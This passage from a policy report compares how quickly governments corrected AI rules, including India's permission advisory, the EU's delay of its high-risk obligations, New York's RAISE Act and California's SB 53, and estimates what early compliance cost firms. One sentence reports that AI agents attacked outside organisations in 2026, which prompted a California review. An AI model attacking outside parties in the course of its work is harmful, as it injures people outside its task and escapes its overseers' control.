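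California must also publish its criteria for choosing auditors, or "verification organisations", by May 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

### How quickly governments have reversed themselves

India corrected a permission rule faster than any other government discussed here. On March 1, 2024, soon after Google's Gemini angered officials with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory. The ministry told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to report back within 15 days. After start-ups and investors protested, a minister said the advisory was meant for large platforms. On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement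 and asking for warning labels instead.

The EU needed about eight months to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the standards and guidelines that companies needed weren't ready (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Member states gave final approval on June 29, 2026, after concern that neither companies nor regulators were ready (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The change took effect six days before the original deadline.

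| Correction | Started | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| India drops its permission requirement | March 1, 2024 | March 15, 2024 | 2 weeks |
| US lifts its controls on Anthropic's models | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 18 days |
| New York amends its RAISE Act | December 19, 2025 | March 2026 | About 3 months |
| EU postpones its high-risk duties | November 19, 2025 | July 27, 2026 | About 8 months |

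The two quickest corrections reversed decisions that a single ministry or department had made without a vote. The EU's delay took longer to adopt because the Parliament and the member states had to agree to it. The procedure that let officials reverse the first two decisions quickly had also let them act without much consultation, so a slower process might have prevented the mistakes.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the postponement moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models, including the largest, stayed on schedule. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that a delay mostly leaves those demands in place.

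### What change costs firms that have already complied

A company that met the original European deadline may now be worse off than one that waited. The German statistics office estimates that compliance for a high-risk system costs roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year after that. A company that was ready in August 2026 pays about $133,000 in running costs over the extra 16 months. If it could have earned 8% a year on the initial $600,000, it also loses about $64,000. Complying early therefore costs it about $197,000, even if all its work is still useful in December 2027.

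Some of the work done to comply with a rule may not be reusable after the rule is corrected. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the EU is moving its requirements for AI in machinery into a separate regulation, which will apply from August 2028. A manufacturer that prepared for the AI Act will have to check its documents against the new text. Complying early may still increase customers' trust and gives staff experience, but these benefits are hard to value.

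The postponement could also affect how companies respond to the next deadline. If a company sees a 50% chance of another delay like this one, it expects to save about $98,000 by waiting. It will wait unless rushing later, or risking a fine, would cost more. If enough companies wait, few will be ready on time, and the government will face pressure to postpone again.

New York avoided most of this cost by amending its law before it took effect. California has less chance to do so, because developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations, Newsom ordered a review of several measures from SB 1047 (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Developers may soon have to replace reporting procedures they set up less than a year earlier. But California would at least be responding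 to new evidence of danger, whereas the EU delayed its rules largely because the supporting documents were late.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues argue that California's early choices in carrying out SB 53, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also want further measures to follow SB 53, and call for stronger evaluation and better information on serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI, but neither company has an obvious interest in asking for more incident reports.

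California can make these changes without forcing developers to start their compliance work again. A shorter reporting deadline mainly requires them to have staff on call, while a new definition of a covered developer could make a whole compliance programme unnecessary. The state could therefore review the definitions on fixed dates and change the reporting details more often.

Transition periods also help. The EU gave developers until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were on the market before August 2, 2025. This spared developers from documenting old models in a hurry, but it also gave them a reason to release new ones before the August 2025 cut-off, perhaps with less testing.
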